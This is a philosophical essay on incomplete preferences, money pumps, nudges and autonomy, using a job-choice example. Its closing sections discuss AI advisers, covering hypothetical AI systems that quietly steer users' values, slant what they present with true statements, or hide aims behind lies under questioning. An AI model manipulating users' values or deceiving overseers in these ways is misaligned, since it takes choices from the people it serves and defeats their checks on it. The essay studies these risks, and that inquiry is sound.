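An adviser can also make Nora incoherent with advice that sounds sensible each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Jay, who can choose a very stimulating job with low pay, a somewhat stimulating job with decent pay, or a dull job with very good pay. He prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because neither difference in pay seems large enough to justify a duller job. But he prefers the third to the first, because the difference in pay is too large to pass up.

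Suppose Nora is also offered a teaching post. The research post is the most stimulating and pays the least, the teaching post is the dullest and pays the most, and the hospital post is in between on both. An adviser could tell her to ignore the difference in pay between research and hospital work, and between hospital work and teaching. He could then tell her that the difference between research and teaching is too large to ignore. If she follows all of this advice, her strict preferences form a cycle, with research over hospital work, hospital work over teaching, and teaching over research.

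The cycle is a structural fault whether or not gaps are rational. But if completeness is a requirement, it is less clear whether the adviser has made her less coherent overall. If she could not rank any two of the three jobs before, he has closed three gaps while creating one cycle. He has induced some incoherence, but she is less coherent overall only if the cycle is a worse fault than the gaps. Most people would probably say it is, which suggests that gaps are at most a minor fault.

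Cyclic preferences can also do great damage without an exploiter. The same encyclopedia entry describes Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a device that gives him an electric current. Each week he can raise the current by an amount too small to feel and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting. He prefers each increase to stopping, and after enough of them he is in excruciating pain that no fortune could make up for. Nora can also end up with something she likes much less than what she started with, but she does not prefer any of the steps along the way.

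### A series of swaps with no limit

Suppose Nora holds the research post and a broker offers her four swaps, one after another. She accepts them all.

| Nora holds | First weighting | Second weighting | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | |
| B | 6 | 8 | Loses 4, gains 4 |
| A minus $3,000 | 7 | 1 | Gains 1, loses 7 |
| B minus $3,000 | 3 | 5 | Loses 4, gains 4 |
| A minus $6,000 | 4 | −2 | Gains 1, loses 7 |

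Each swap raises one score and lowers the other, so she cannot rank what she gives up against what she gets. But each round of two swaps costs her $3,000, which lowers her score by 3 points on both weightings. She ends up with something she ranks below A, B and A minus $3,000, each of which she held earlier.

The broker can repeat this forever, because each pay cut lowers the scores of both jobs equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. After $n$ rounds, Nora has the research post at $3,000n$ dollars below its original salary. Twenty rounds would cost her $60,000, and enough rounds would exceed any sum. He could also take almost $4,000 at each swap, or nearly $8,000 a round, which is the full width of the range in which she has no preference. In real life, her weightings would probably change before her salary ran out, but she could still lose a great deal.

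Nora could also stop at any point. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a series of offers in which someone with cyclic preferences is rationally required to pay over $1,000,000 at the first offer. At $3,000 a round, the broker would need 334 rounds to take that much from Nora, and she could refuse every swap without going against her preferences.

Nora's attitudes do not conflict at any point in the series, so the broker has made her incoherent only if there is a structural requirement on choices over time. Otherwise he has only made her worse off by her own ranking.

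### Whether an irrational series needs an irrational step

Gustafsson's principle of Rational Decomposition implies that if nothing is wrong with Nora's beliefs or preferences, her series of swaps can be irrational only if one of the swaps is. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* approaches the question through three principles that are each plausible but cannot all be true:

- When no risk is involved, it is less rational to make a series of choices that you know will leave you with something worse than another series would have, compared with a series that you do not know to have this defect.
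- If one series is less rational than another, the difference must come from the rationality of the individual choices.
- When only the value of the options matters, choosing one is more rational than choosing another only if some difference in value between the available options favors it.

To see the conflict, suppose Nora gave up A plus $1,000 for B, and can now keep B or take A. If she takes A, she ends up with something worse than what she gave up, so the first two principles imply that B is the more rational choice. Suppose instead that she gave up B plus $1,000 for A, and can now keep A or take B. By the same reasoning, A is the more rational choice. But she is choosing between the same two jobs in both cases, so if only the available options matter, the more rational choice cannot change from one case to the other.

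Someone could reject the second principle and say that a series can be irrational even though each choice in it is fine. Like Gustafsson, the article replies that calling the series irrational has no practical force unless it affects what Nora should do at some point. If it counts against swapping B for A minus $3,000, then a job she no longer has can affect what she should choose, which contradicts the third principle. If we instead assess the choice and the series separately, with no overall answer, she would constantly face conflicts, because every choice completes many series, including the series of all her choices so far.

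Rejecting the third principle would let Nora's past options count in her choice, as the history-sensitive rules of Thornley and Petersen do. The article shares Gustafsson's objection that this gives weight to a sunk cost, but it allows her to use the past as a tie-breaker. Suppose someone has dug half a canal, and finishing it would be exactly as good as abandoning it. She may let the work already done decide the matter, but rationality doesn't require her to. In the same way, Nora may refuse A minus $3,000 because she once had A, but she would be no less rational if she accepted it.

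The article therefore rejects the first principle and concludes that a person can money-pump herself without being any less rational. To support this, it compares her to two parents who have the same preferences about their child's future. One chooses between A and B for the child, and the other chooses whether to keep that option or switch to a worse version of the one the first parent turned down. Neither parent has a preference between their own two options, whatever the other does, so neither can reach an outcome they prefer by changing only their own choice. Yet they may end up with A minus $3,000 when they could have had A. The article argues that the same is true of one person at two times.

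This comparison is persuasive if the parents cannot plan together. If they could easily have agreed to stick with the first choice, we might well criticize them for not doing so. Nora is more like parents who can plan, since she makes both choices and remembers the first when she makes the second. The article assumes that she cannot commit herself to later choices. This is fair for isolating the question, but it leaves out the ability that defenders of plans and history-sensitive rules think people should use.

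People can also end up worse off by their own standards without a broker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses John Broome's example of Abraham, who must choose between submitting to God by sacrificing his son Isaac and saving Isaac's life. If neither option is better and they are not equally good, Abraham could reasonably set out for the mountain and then reasonably turn back at its foot. But by then he has badly damaged his son's trust, so two reasonable decisions have left him worse off than if he had never set out.

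In such cases the fault may lie in how people act on their incomplete preferences, not in the preferences themselves. *Choices Without Preferences* allows for this by dividing the theory of rational choice into a theory of preference and a theory of "implementation", which covers how to act on preferences that do not settle every choice.

Its simulations compared pairs of traders who had the same incomplete preferences and received the same 50 random offers, but followed different policies for choosing within a gap. Each trader held two goods, and each good had two scores that the trader could not trade off. Traders who chose at random within a gap often ended up with goods that were clearly worse, by their own preferences, than those of traders who declined every swap they did not prefer. They ended up with clearly better goods in only 0.24% of comparisons. Treating past choices as precedents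 worked about as well as declining, but it lost much of its advantage when traders forgot 10% of their precedents each round.

If Nora declined every swap she did not prefer, she would keep the research post and the broker would get nothing. She could do this without forming a preference or remembering her past options, so it is hard to blame the loss on her preference gap alone. This does not show that accepting the swaps is irrational, because a policy can be wise without being rationally required.

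### What Nora knew

Suppose Nora knew that the broker would make exactly four offers and would stop if she refused one. Under Gustafsson's rule of precaution, she would have to keep A minus $3,000 at the third offer, because going on could leave her with A minus $6,000. She would therefore expect the first swap to leave her with either B or A minus $3,000, so the rule would require her to refuse it and keep A.

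If the broker kept his plan secret, this criticism does not apply, because the requirement to take precautions applies only to people who know what choices they face. The first principle in *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* likewise concerns outcomes that a person knows in advance. If Nora thought the first swap was the only one, she did nothing wrong by accepting it.

When the second offer comes, she knows that she gave up A and that the broker is now offering her the same job for $3,000 less. A history-sensitive rule that also counts options from before a surprise would forbid her to accept. If rationality requires her to follow such a rule, the broker has led her to choose irrationally. If only her current options matter, she may accept, and none of her choices in the series is irrational. By the third offer, she also has evidence of what the broker is doing, so it is harder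 for her to plead ignorance.

If completeness is a requirement, Nora's preferences were already defective, and the broker exploited the defect without adding to it. If gaps are permitted, he made her incoherent only if rationality requires her to take past options into account. The safest conclusion is that he made her worse off by her own ranking. That criticism still rests on her own attitudes, and we can make it without knowing which job is better. But it doesn't apply to the one-sided reminders, which leave her with a job she now prefers and did not previously rank below the other.

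### What beliefs and attention add

The other ideals in Noggle's 1996 account, which concern belief, attention and emotion, rule out several influences that the requirements on desire allow. The false claim about the hospital gives Nora a false belief. The broker does the same if he lets her think the first swap will be the last. The recruiter's confusing talk fits a tactic Noggle describes, in which a manipulator gives someone so much irrelevant information that she cannot concentrate on what is relevant.

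An adviser can also direct attention by making an option more noticeable. *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (Noggle 2018) considers such nudges under two views of manipulation. They do not seem manipulative if manipulation is a kind of pressure. Noggle favors the view that it is a kind of trickery, on which a nudge is manipulative when it makes a fact stand out more than its true relevance and importance warrant. Highlighting a fact that is both true and important is not manipulative on either view. On the trickery view, putting the hospital post first could be manipulative if it made the post seem more important than it is.

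The one-sided reminders are harder to judge, because it is unclear how important the facts are to someone who has not settled her values. Suppose, as before, that more time with patients would add 5 points to a job on Nora's second weighting and subtract 1 on her first. If an adviser makes patient time seem worth 20 points, he exaggerates its importance on both weightings. If he makes it seem worth 5, he gives it the importance it has on her second weighting. The ideal of proportionate attention rules out the exaggeration but does not settle whether making patient time seem worth 5 points is acceptable.

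Leaving facts out is easier to criticize. Laboratory time matters on both of Nora's weightings, so an adviser who keeps her from thinking about it hides something relevant whichever weighting she settles on. But he could mention laboratory time fairly and still describe the jobs in a way that reflects only the second weighting. On Noggle's 1996 account, whether he acts manipulatively depends on his own view of the ideals, so if he sincerely believes that the second weighting is right for her, he can lead her to drop the first without manipulating her.

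## Who settles an unsettled preference

An adviser who tells Nora true but one-sided stories can lead her to drop one of her weightings without making her attitudes incoherent. She could still object that it was up to her how to weigh research against hospital work. *Nudges and hard choices* (Raskoff 2022) develops this objection for nudges in medicine. A nudge is a small change in how someone presents options that predictably affects what people decide, such as putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria.

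### Two models of choice

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made nudges popular, call them "libertarian paternalist". They are paternalist because they are meant to benefit the person, and libertarian because she can still choose otherwise. Raskoff argues that this defence relies on a Standard Model of choice, in which people have complete preferences. Suppose Alex is choosing between pancakes and oatmeal. She cares about taste and health, and has a settled rate for trading one against the other. If the oatmeal's health benefits outweigh the pancakes' better taste, she prefers the oatmeal and should rationally order it. She might order pancakes anyway because she is weak-willed or because they catch her eye. A nudge toward oatmeal then helps her do what she already prefers.

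On this model, someone can violate Alex's autonomy only by getting her to choose something she likes less or by taking options away. A well-designed nudge does neither. Thinking the choice through matters only because it helps Alex find out what she already prefers.

Raskoff's Nonstandard Model allows gaps. Someone deciding whether to become a doctor or a philosopher may have all the relevant information and still have a gap between the two. A nudge cannot help her follow her preference, because she doesn't have one. Raskoff thinks she should first settle how to trade off her values, and then choose the career that fits them better. The two models therefore suggest two kinds of autonomy:

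- **Decisional autonomy** is choosing the option you most prefer from a good enough range.
- **Formative autonomy** is settling the trade-offs between your values, and so settling your preferences.

If an adviser nudges Nora into the hospital post, her decisional autonomy is intact, because she didn't prefer the research post and could still have taken it. But he may have infringed her formative autonomy, which Raskoff thinks matters because the weights people give their values are a large part of who they are.

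Who settles an unsettled preference does not always matter much. If a restaurant gives Alex a menu of healthy dishes and keeps a second menu for customers who ask, Raskoff sees no serious objection to nudging her in such a "mundane" choice, even if she has a gap in her preferences between pancakes and oatmeal. A "momentous" choice involves a gap and has a large effect on the person's life or the kind of person she becomes. The boundary between the two is imprecise. Raskoff's examples of choices that can be momentous include which career to pursue, whether to continue an unexpected pregnancy, and whether to have chemotherapy that is unlikely to work or die comfortably in a hospice.

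### Drifting and adapting

In Raskoff's main example, a student torn between medicine and philosophy sees her academic adviser, who has already registered her for premedical courses. He gives her pamphlets about the entrance exam and medical schools with alumni on their admissions committees. When she says she is seriously considering philosophy too, he tells her she is free to cancel. People tend to stick with a default and avoid whatever looks like a loss, so she may well stay on the medical track. If he had registered her for philosophy, the same tendencies would have favored philosophy.

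Raskoff describes two ways this could turn out badly. The student may drift, becoming a doctor because it is the easiest path without ever settling whether she prefers it, and she may then feel alienated from her career. Or she may drift and later adapt, coming to prefer medicine because it is the life she has. Raskoff thinks adapting is arguably worse, because the adviser has settled her preferences for her. In either case, she may be no worse off than she would have been as a philosopher. The objection is that the adviser steered her away from a chance to decide for herself how to weigh her values.

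This standard can rank influences in the opposite order from coherence. If Nora takes the hospital post because it came first on a list, she still cannot rank her options. If an adviser's one-sided stories get her to drop a weighting, he has given her a preference, which seems worse for her formative autonomy. But if rationality requires complete preferences, only the stories make her more coherent.

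The argument also undermines a common defence of nudges, that they are easy to resist and so work mainly on people without strong preferences. Raskoff replies that these people include those with gaps in their preferences, who may be especially easy to steer. When the choice is momentous, they are also the people for whom settling their own preferences matters most.

### Whether people can settle a gap by committing

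If nothing in Nora's values favors one weighting over the other, it is unclear what she could base her decision on. Raskoff admits in *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* that it remains a puzzle how anyone can settle incomplete preferences, especially rationally or autonomously.

Ruth Chang answers that people can create reasons. *Hard Choices* distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts outside a person's will, from will-based reasons, which exist because she commits to something. When her given reasons leave two options on a par, she can commit to some feature of one of them. If Nora commits to the intellectual excitement of research, that excitement gives her a new reason to take the research post, and she may then have most reason to take it. Someone else in her position could commit to helping patients and have most reason to take the hospital post.

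Chang limits this power to cases where the given reasons have run out, so people cannot give themselves most reason to murder someone by committing to it. A commitment differs from a promise because nobody else has to accept it. It also differs from resolute choice because it need not depend on earlier choices and does not bind the person later, so Nora could withdraw her commitment a moment after making it.

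Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, supports the view by pointing to differences between people. Some have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach, and she thinks passive facts about their psychology do not plausibly explain this. She also argues that people often keep deliberating after concluding that their reasons have run out, and that this can seem rational. If deliberation could only uncover existing reasons, they would be wasting their time, so perhaps they are creating new ones.

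Elson replies in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* that continued deliberation can be worthwhile even when one option is better. Elson once kept comparing travel insurance policies after finding one that seemed best, partly for reassurance. A prisoner who is certain which of two escape plans is better, but has to wait an hour, can sensibly keep thinking it over. But nobody should agonize over whether to choose a riper bunch of bananas or a bigger one, even if neither is better. So whether it makes sense to keep deliberating depends on the benefits and drawbacks of doing so, and people who continue need not be creating reasons.

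*Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint* (Schaab, 2019) raises a different problem. Suppose Nora commits to research and then signs with the hospital. She may have failed to act on her commitment or dropped it. If she can drop it at will, it is hard to see what would count as failing to act on it, and Schaab doubts that a reason nobody can fail to follow is a genuine reason. Schaab suggests that people who commit hold themselves accountable, and so take on an obligation to themselves. Chang concedes, in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, that a power to create reasons by willing seems mysterious.

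Raskoff draws on Chang's account of will-based reasons, but the objection to nudges requires only that people have some way to settle their own trade-offs. Elson thinks that if desires provide reasons, people can change their reasons by changing their desires, for instance by reflecting vividly on what an option involves. Nora could picture her days in the laboratory and on the ward until one weighting no longer seemed right to her. She would then have settled her preferences herself, even if Chang is wrong about the will.

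### Whether picking at random is good enough

In *Hard Choices*, Chang says that drifting is a rational response, as committing is, because someone who drifts doesn't act against her given reasons. Elson agrees that drifting is often respectable. So Raskoff cannot base the objection on Chang's theory of rationality alone. It also needs the claim that a life in which someone settles her own values is more autonomous and that this is worth protecting.

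Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing from picking. As Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, they say that people choose only when differences in their preferences determine what they take. By that definition, Nora can only pick until she forms a preference. Stone argues in *The Concept of Picking* that picking and choosing need different justifications, but that each is as desirable as the other in the right circumstances.

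Raskoff thinks a career is the wrong choice to settle by coin toss, because tossing a coin between medicine and philosophy would not do justice to what is at stake. Reuter and Messerli, in *How Not to Characterize a Hard Choice*, list the inappropriateness of random procedures as one of two central claims philosophers make about hard choices. But discomfort with a coin toss is weak evidence that it would be a mistake. Elson imagines having to pick the shortest tall man in a crowded room, where each extra millimetre of height costs £1. Most people would think about it for a while, but they would eventually pick someone arbitrarily and do no better than if they had picked at once.

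Settling a trade-off gives a person a preference between the options, which a coin toss does not. Suppose Nora tosses a coin, takes the research post, and then hears that the hospital will pay $3,000 more. The hospital post now scores 9 on her first weighting and 11 on her second, while the research post scores 10 and 4. She still cannot rank them, so she could switch without going against any preference. If she had settled on her first weighting, she would prefer to stay, by 10 to 9. But if nothing favored that weighting, settling on it was as arbitrary as the toss. The value of settling would then have to come from her having done it herself, and people may reasonably disagree about how much that is worth.

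Even if a coin toss is good enough, it does not follow that someone else may fix the result. If an adviser steers Nora toward the hospital because he wants her there, his aims decide her career, whereas nobody else's aims would decide it if she tossed a fair coin. Elson describes a person who cannot determine which of two options is best and may see either of two therapists, each of whom will strengthen his desire for a different option. That seems acceptable partly because he decides whether to go and which therapist to see.

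### Three defences of nudging

One defence of steering is that some influence is unavoidable. An adviser who describes two jobs has to mention one first. Raskoff accepts this but points out that people can still present options in better or worse ways. For example, a nudge can prompt patients to reflect before they decide, or doctors to have difficult conversations with them. Raskoff's main worry about waiting periods and ultrasound requirements for abortion is that they push in one direction. Raskoff knows of no US state that requires anyone to deliberate for 24 hours before deciding to continue a pregnancy. An adviser could avoid pushing Nora in one direction by asking what she would miss about each job before favouring either.

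In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch agrees that there is no nudge-free starting point, but argues that intentions still matter. He distinguishes two parts of autonomy: having the final say, and living by one's deep commitments. Full autonomy also requires that a person live by her commitments because she had the final say. Suppose a customer keeps kosher but finds bacon tempting, and a cafeteria owner moves the bacon away from eye level to help him. The customer can still take it, and he keeps to his commitment, but largely because the owner intervened. If the owner had put the bacon there for some unrelated reason, the effect would be the same, but we would usually not mention its position when explaining the customer's choice. Enoch therefore thinks the intentional nudge reduces the customer's autonomy more.

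This account is harder to apply to Nora because her commitments do not favor either job. Enoch discusses a customer who does not care which brand of chocolate he buys, and says that nudging him still offends against autonomy, since it would have broken the link if he had cared. He adds that the offence is trivial when the choice is trivial. But Nora does care, and the things she cares about conflict. Raskoff's account fits her case better, since it identifies something the adviser did for her that she could have done herself.

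Another defence is that people may want someone to steer them. Nora might be tired of deliberating and ask a friend to push her towards one option. Enoch thinks even an open nudge reduces autonomy somewhat, but that many open nudges are not wrong if the person has consented. Whether a nudge is wrong depends on what the nudger owes the other person. For example, someone may owe it to a partner not to put off discussing holiday plans until after a good meal, when the partner is more likely to give in.

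On Raskoff's view, Nora may still drift if she follows her friend's push. But she turned down the chance to settle her preferences, and her friend did not take it from her, so the friend's push is hardly objectionable. Still, asking for a push does not mean agreeing to a month of one-sided stories from someone who wants her to work at the hospital.

The last defence is that nudges do not bypass reasoning. Neil Levy argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* that well-designed nudges present reasons to psychological mechanisms whose function is to respond to such reasons. Parmer replies that this depends on an account of when those mechanisms work properly. A tobacco advertisement can draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, which is not a good reason to buy cigarettes.

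Gaps in preferences also create a difficulty for Levy's defence of nudges. According to Parmer, Levy thinks nudges dispose people to respond to considerations in proportion to their actual strength as reasons. But Nora hasn't settled how to weigh time with patients against time in the laboratory. A nudge can give her a genuine reason to take the hospital post and also determine how much weight she gives that reason. Levy's defence is more convincing for a nudge that reminds her of things she has overlooked about both jobs.

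### Evidence from medical choices

Scott Halpern and colleagues studied advance directives, in which patients record the care they want in case they later cannot decide. Raskoff reports that seriously ill patients were more likely to choose whichever type of care, comfort-oriented or life-extending, was the default on the form. In a follow-up paper, Gorin and colleagues noted that no patient changed their choice after learning about the default. They concluded that when patients lack preferences of their own, clinicians may nudge them toward what is best for them.

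Raskoff concludes the opposite, that these are the patients whose formative autonomy is at risk. The fact that nobody changed their choice is also only weak evidence that they endorsed it, because someone who cannot rank the options has no preference that would make her switch, whichever default she started with.

*Structuring healthcare advance directives* found similar effects among Chinese patients with advanced cancer. When comfort care was the default, 32.6% chose it, compared with 16.3% on a form without a default. When life-extending care was the default, 66% chose it, compared with 37.2% without one. However, 58.1% chose life-extending care on another form without a default, so the size of the effect depends on which form is the baseline. The study concluded that the patients had no deep preferences about treatment. But defaults could also sway people who are indifferent or who do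 not know what the treatments involve. A sweetening test would at least separate preference gaps from indifference.

Inarimori and Maeda (2026), in *Influence of selective phrasing on consent to DNAR*, tested how a doctor's wording affects consent to a "do not attempt resuscitation" order. They asked Japanese crowdworkers to imagine that their elderly mother was in a coma and unlikely to improve, and that a doctor asked whether they would want life-saving measures if her heart or breathing stopped. Each participant read one version of the doctor's wording.

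| Experiment | Final sample | What the doctor said | Share who declined resuscitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | Either that resuscitation might slightly prolong her life, or that it might make her suffer more | 52.6% after the benefit, 79.3% after the harm |
| 2 | 332 | Both statements, in different orders | 72.6% with the benefit last, 76.2% with the harm last |
| 3 | 157 | Ended with either "natural" care or a slightly longer life | 79% with natural care last, 73% with longer life last |

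Only the difference in the first experiment was statistically significant. The third experiment does not establish the abstract's claim that describing the order as natural end-of-life care went with higher agreement. Both versions mentioned natural care, and only the version that ended with it also mentioned suffering, so the design could not isolate the effect of the word "natural". The numbers for the second experiment do not add up, since 400 recruits minus 78 exclusions leaves 322 people, not 332.

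The two groups in the first experiment received different information, so it does not strictly test framing. A person with complete preferences could reasonably change her answer on learning that resuscitation might cause more suffering. The second experiment comes closer to testing framing because both groups read the same two statements. It found no clear effect.

None of the experiments tests for gaps in people's preferences. Each participant answered only once, nobody saw a slightly improved option, and everyone was deciding for a parent. The results suggest that a doctor can influence a serious decision by choosing which true statement to make, much as Nora's adviser does with his stories. Inarimori and Maeda conclude that doctors can do this without limiting people's options or compromising their autonomy. On Raskoff's distinction, however, leaving people's options open protects only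 their decisional autonomy.

### Whether a standard of coherence can absorb the objection

A defender of a purely structural standard might point out that people have preferences about how their values should form. If Nora wants her weightings to come from her own reflection, the adviser's one-sided stories go against that preference, so perhaps they fail the structural test after all.

But if Nora does not know what the adviser did, her attitudes do not conflict. She prefers the hospital post, wants her preferences to come from her own reflection, and believes that they did. Her belief is false and her wish is unfulfilled, but neither makes her incoherent, any more than wanting sunshine on a rainy day would.

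If Nora finds out, she may become incoherent, because she now relies on a preference she thinks she should not rely on. But under the structural test, the person who told her the truth would then have induced the incoherence. She could become coherent again by reopening the question, or by no longer caring where her preference came from. An adviser who persuaded her not to care would also pass the test.

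Some people have no preferences about how their values should form, and others may have incomplete ones. Nora, for example, might be unable to rank deciding alone against deciding with help. Enoch leaves open whether a person's autonomy still gives others reasons when she does not care about it. Raskoff's objection does not seem to depend on a preference about how one's values form, because the academic adviser deprives the student of a chance to settle her values even if she has never thought about how they should form.

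Chang's work also lends some support to this conclusion, because Chang (2022) describes the normativity she is interested in as a matter of substantive rationality. Nora could be equally coherent whether she commits to the hospital post, drifts into it or adopts the adviser's weighting.

A defender could instead ask whether the adviser respected Nora's own preferences about how to form her values. We could answer this without knowing which job is better, an attraction it shares with the structural approach. The question resembles the criticism that the broker left her worse off by her own ranking. But we would also need to know how she came to prefer the hospital post, and we cannot learn that by checking whether her attitudes fit together.

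## AI advisers and people with unsettled values

Researchers who want AI systems to help people without manipulating them face the same problem as Nora's adviser. In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Stuart Armstrong imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums but has no time to look through them all. The valet would be manipulating him by putting the best pictures of one grandnephew on top, but not by choosing a representative selection.

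The case gets harder when the billionaire decides to give to charity instead. He has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, and he asks the valet to teach him. The valet could introduce him to effective altruism, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. He could also stress low administrative costs, or appeal to the billionaire's emotions. Each approach fits the billionaire's vague values, but they could lead to very different gifts. Like Nora, he has several admissible weightings, and whatever the valet teaches him will probably rule some of them out.

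Armstrong thinks banning manipulative methods such as lies and threats would achieve little if an AI could convince anyone of anything in an hour's pleasant conversation. We would then have to judge the AI by results, comparing what the billionaire comes to value with what he ideally should value. The AI would therefore have to work out his values first, and Armstrong sees little reason not to have it simply pursue them once it has.

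Armstrong allows that the AI might need to find only a range of acceptable outcomes. For people with gaps in their preferences, there may be nothing more precise to find. An AI that knew everything about Nora's values would know that she has two weightings and has ruled out neither. It could steer her away from a job that comes out worse on both, but it would not know which weighting to encourage, so it would not know whether to steer her toward research or the hospital.

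### Judging an AI by what it is trying to do

In the discussion below Armstrong's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replies that he would not want an AI to make him value something without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation. He could ask the AI what it is trying to achieve, and tell it to stop if it admitted that it wanted to change his values. If it lied, he argues, further questions would probably expose an inconsistency unless it built an elaborate web of lies, which would be a much more blatant failure than a slanted conversation.

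This test could catch an AI that the hospital has secretly set up to recruit Nora. It helps less with the billionaire because an AI can mislead people with true statements, as Armstrong replies. If the billionaire asked what it was doing, it could truthfully say that it was helping him write his will as well as he can. Another participant would look at why the AI raises a topic. On this view, the AI may talk up administrative costs if it has noticed that the billionaire is frugal, but not if it does so because those costs make charities easier for it to evaluate.

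Wei Dai describes a problem that could occur even if an AI had no hidden motive. Suppose an AI openly tells Christiano that he probably ought to value something new, and offers to explain the arguments for and against. The AI is honest, but it gives too much weight to some kinds of moral argument, and its effort to be clear also makes those arguments very convincing. Christiano could question it for as long as he liked, get honest answers, and still end up with the wrong values.

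Christiano answers that the AI should change users' values only in the way they currently want. Dai replies that users may have little idea how they want their values to change, in which case the AI's own tendencies would largely determine the changes. Christiano agrees that this is a real problem but thinks it is less urgent than getting AI to try to help people at all. He also suggests that changes in work, schooling and religion over the past few centuries may have changed people's values more than AI will, and in ways those people did not endorse.

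Dai's point applies to Nora if she cannot rank deciding alone against deciding with help. An adviser instructed to change her values only as she wishes would then face another gap in her preferences. A sincere adviser who openly believes that the hospital weighting is right for her also passes Christiano's test, as under Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation.

### Is there a line between counsel and manipulation?

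Steven Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that nobody has found a principled line between good counsel and manipulation, and that there may be none. Byrnes says we ordinarily think someone has been manipulated when we attribute their actions to another person's will instead of their own. But this treats a person's own will as uncaused, when biology and circumstances shape everyone's desires. The better an AI can predict how each remark will change someone, the less sense this distinction makes for the AI. People also tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

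Byrnes considers several replacements for the ordinary idea:

- **Penalize any change in the user's values.** This would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy, since such a conversation can change what someone cares about.
- **Compare the change with ideal reflection.** Counsel would move people toward what they would conclude with unlimited time to think, and manipulation would move them away. Byrnes doubts that such reflection always has a definite result.
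- **Inform people without aiming at what they end up wanting.** Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions well. But an AI cannot explain something difficult without caring whether the listener understands it, and a new understanding can change what people want.

The last proposal works better for Nora than for the cases that worry Byrnes, who wants AI to explain surprising truths about AI safety. An adviser can try hard to help her understand both jobs without aiming for either weighting. We could partly check this by asking whether the AI would explain as much if she were leaning the other way. An adviser with no target weighting would still have to decide which facts deserve her time, but it would have no reason to send her a month of stories about patients and nothing about research.

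Some commenters think Byrnes makes the problem look worse than it is. One points out that people can consent to influence, as they do in therapy or coaching. Another replies that some clients later feel manipulated. A third proposes telling the AI to avoid whatever its user would regard as manipulation and to report borderline cases. However, an AI with its own goals might find influences that a user would reject beforehand but accept once they had begun to work.

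We can at least define deception without mentioning free will. Someone deceives you if they give you false beliefs and you then act on those beliefs in a way that serves their preferences. But this definition does not cover the one-sided stories, which need not give Nora any false beliefs.

John Wentworth suspects that a precise notion of non-manipulation exists. He reasons that a capable mind breaks problems into smaller ones, and that it would work badly if the part handling one problem kept taking over the parts handling others. Any such mind must therefore have some way to prevent this, though he does not know what it is. Even if he is right, the solution would protect goals that each part already has, whereas Nora has not yet settled the goal that an adviser is supposed to leave alone.

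### What a test of coherence can offer

A coherence test avoids Armstrong's main difficulty because an AI could apply it without first working out what the billionaire should value. The AI would only have to check whether its advice would give him cyclic preferences or leave him intending to support one charity while believing he ought to support another.

But almost everything the valet might teach the billionaire passes this test, as the one-sided stories did in Nora's case. He could become a coherent effective altruist or a coherent patron of his home town. If a developer trained an AI only to keep its users coherent, the AI would be free to choose between these outcomes for reasons that had nothing to do with the billionaire.

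The test also applies to only one person at a time. Suppose a million people who are torn between research and hospital work consult the same AI, which has a slight tendency from its training to dwell on patients. They could all end up coherent while research loses many recruits. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite evidence of similar effects. Generative AI has improved individual creative work while making the results less diverse overall, and recommender systems have made people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied.

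Coherence could therefore serve as a minimum standard for AI advisers, but we need something else to govern their influence within a gap.

### Recognizing a hard choice

An AI could begin by recognizing that Nora has a gap in her preferences. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents cannot do this because their designers build them to find the best option. One standard method combines all objectives into a single score. If an engineer gives Nora's first weighting a 51% share, research scores 7.06 and the hospital 6.98. With a 49% share, research scores 6.94 and the hospital 7.02. The engineer has in effect picked her career, and the result looks the same as it would if she had a slight preference.

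The other standard method, Pareto optimization, removes an option only if another is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. It would keep both of Nora's jobs, but it would also keep a dull job that scores 3 and 2 on her weightings if that job had the shortest commute. The method would also keep both of her jobs if she were indifferent between them, so its results don't show whether she is indifferent or unable to rank them.

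Wang sketches an AI with several scoring functions that reports a preference only when all of them rank the same option higher. This is essentially Nora's rule, so given her two weightings, the AI would correctly report a hard choice. It would still do so if either job paid $1,000 more. But the developers would have to include the right weightings. If they included only mixtures that give the first weighting at least a 60% share, the AI would wrongly report that she prefers research.

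Wang treats chatbots separately, because a chatbot that recommends a holiday in Lisbon is not pursuing its own objectives. A chatbot might learn to predict which options people cannot rank, but Wang doubts that this is feasible, because choices rarely reveal these preference gaps and most people are unfamiliar with the concept. This seems too pessimistic, since Nielsen and Rigotti's participants appeared to distinguish gaps from ties. An AI adviser could also ask Nora whether adding $1,000 to one option would make her prefer it.

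Recognizing that two options cannot be ranked does not settle the choice between them. According to Wang, people can resolve a hard choice by deliberating until they have a preference, but no AI can yet revise its objectives in the same way, and building one that could might be dangerous. This limitation matters less for an AI adviser, because revising its own weightings would not change Nora's.

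### Handing the choice back

Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, proposes that AI should hand hard choices to people. Systems that help with decisions usually recommend one option or treat the options as equal. Chang's Parity Framework adds another output, which marks a choice as hard. In one example, a hiring system finds two candidates on a par: Arun is more productive, while Bing is more creative and better in a team. The committee can commit to productivity, in which case the system gives it just enough extra weight to put Arun ahead and uses the new weight for later candidates. If the committee drifts into hiring Arun without committing, the system records the choice but still treats the comparison as hard.

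Chang holds that the committee must actually make the commitment. If the system only predicted a commitment, or the committee falsely reported one, the system would start ranking later candidates whom the committee still found hard to compare.

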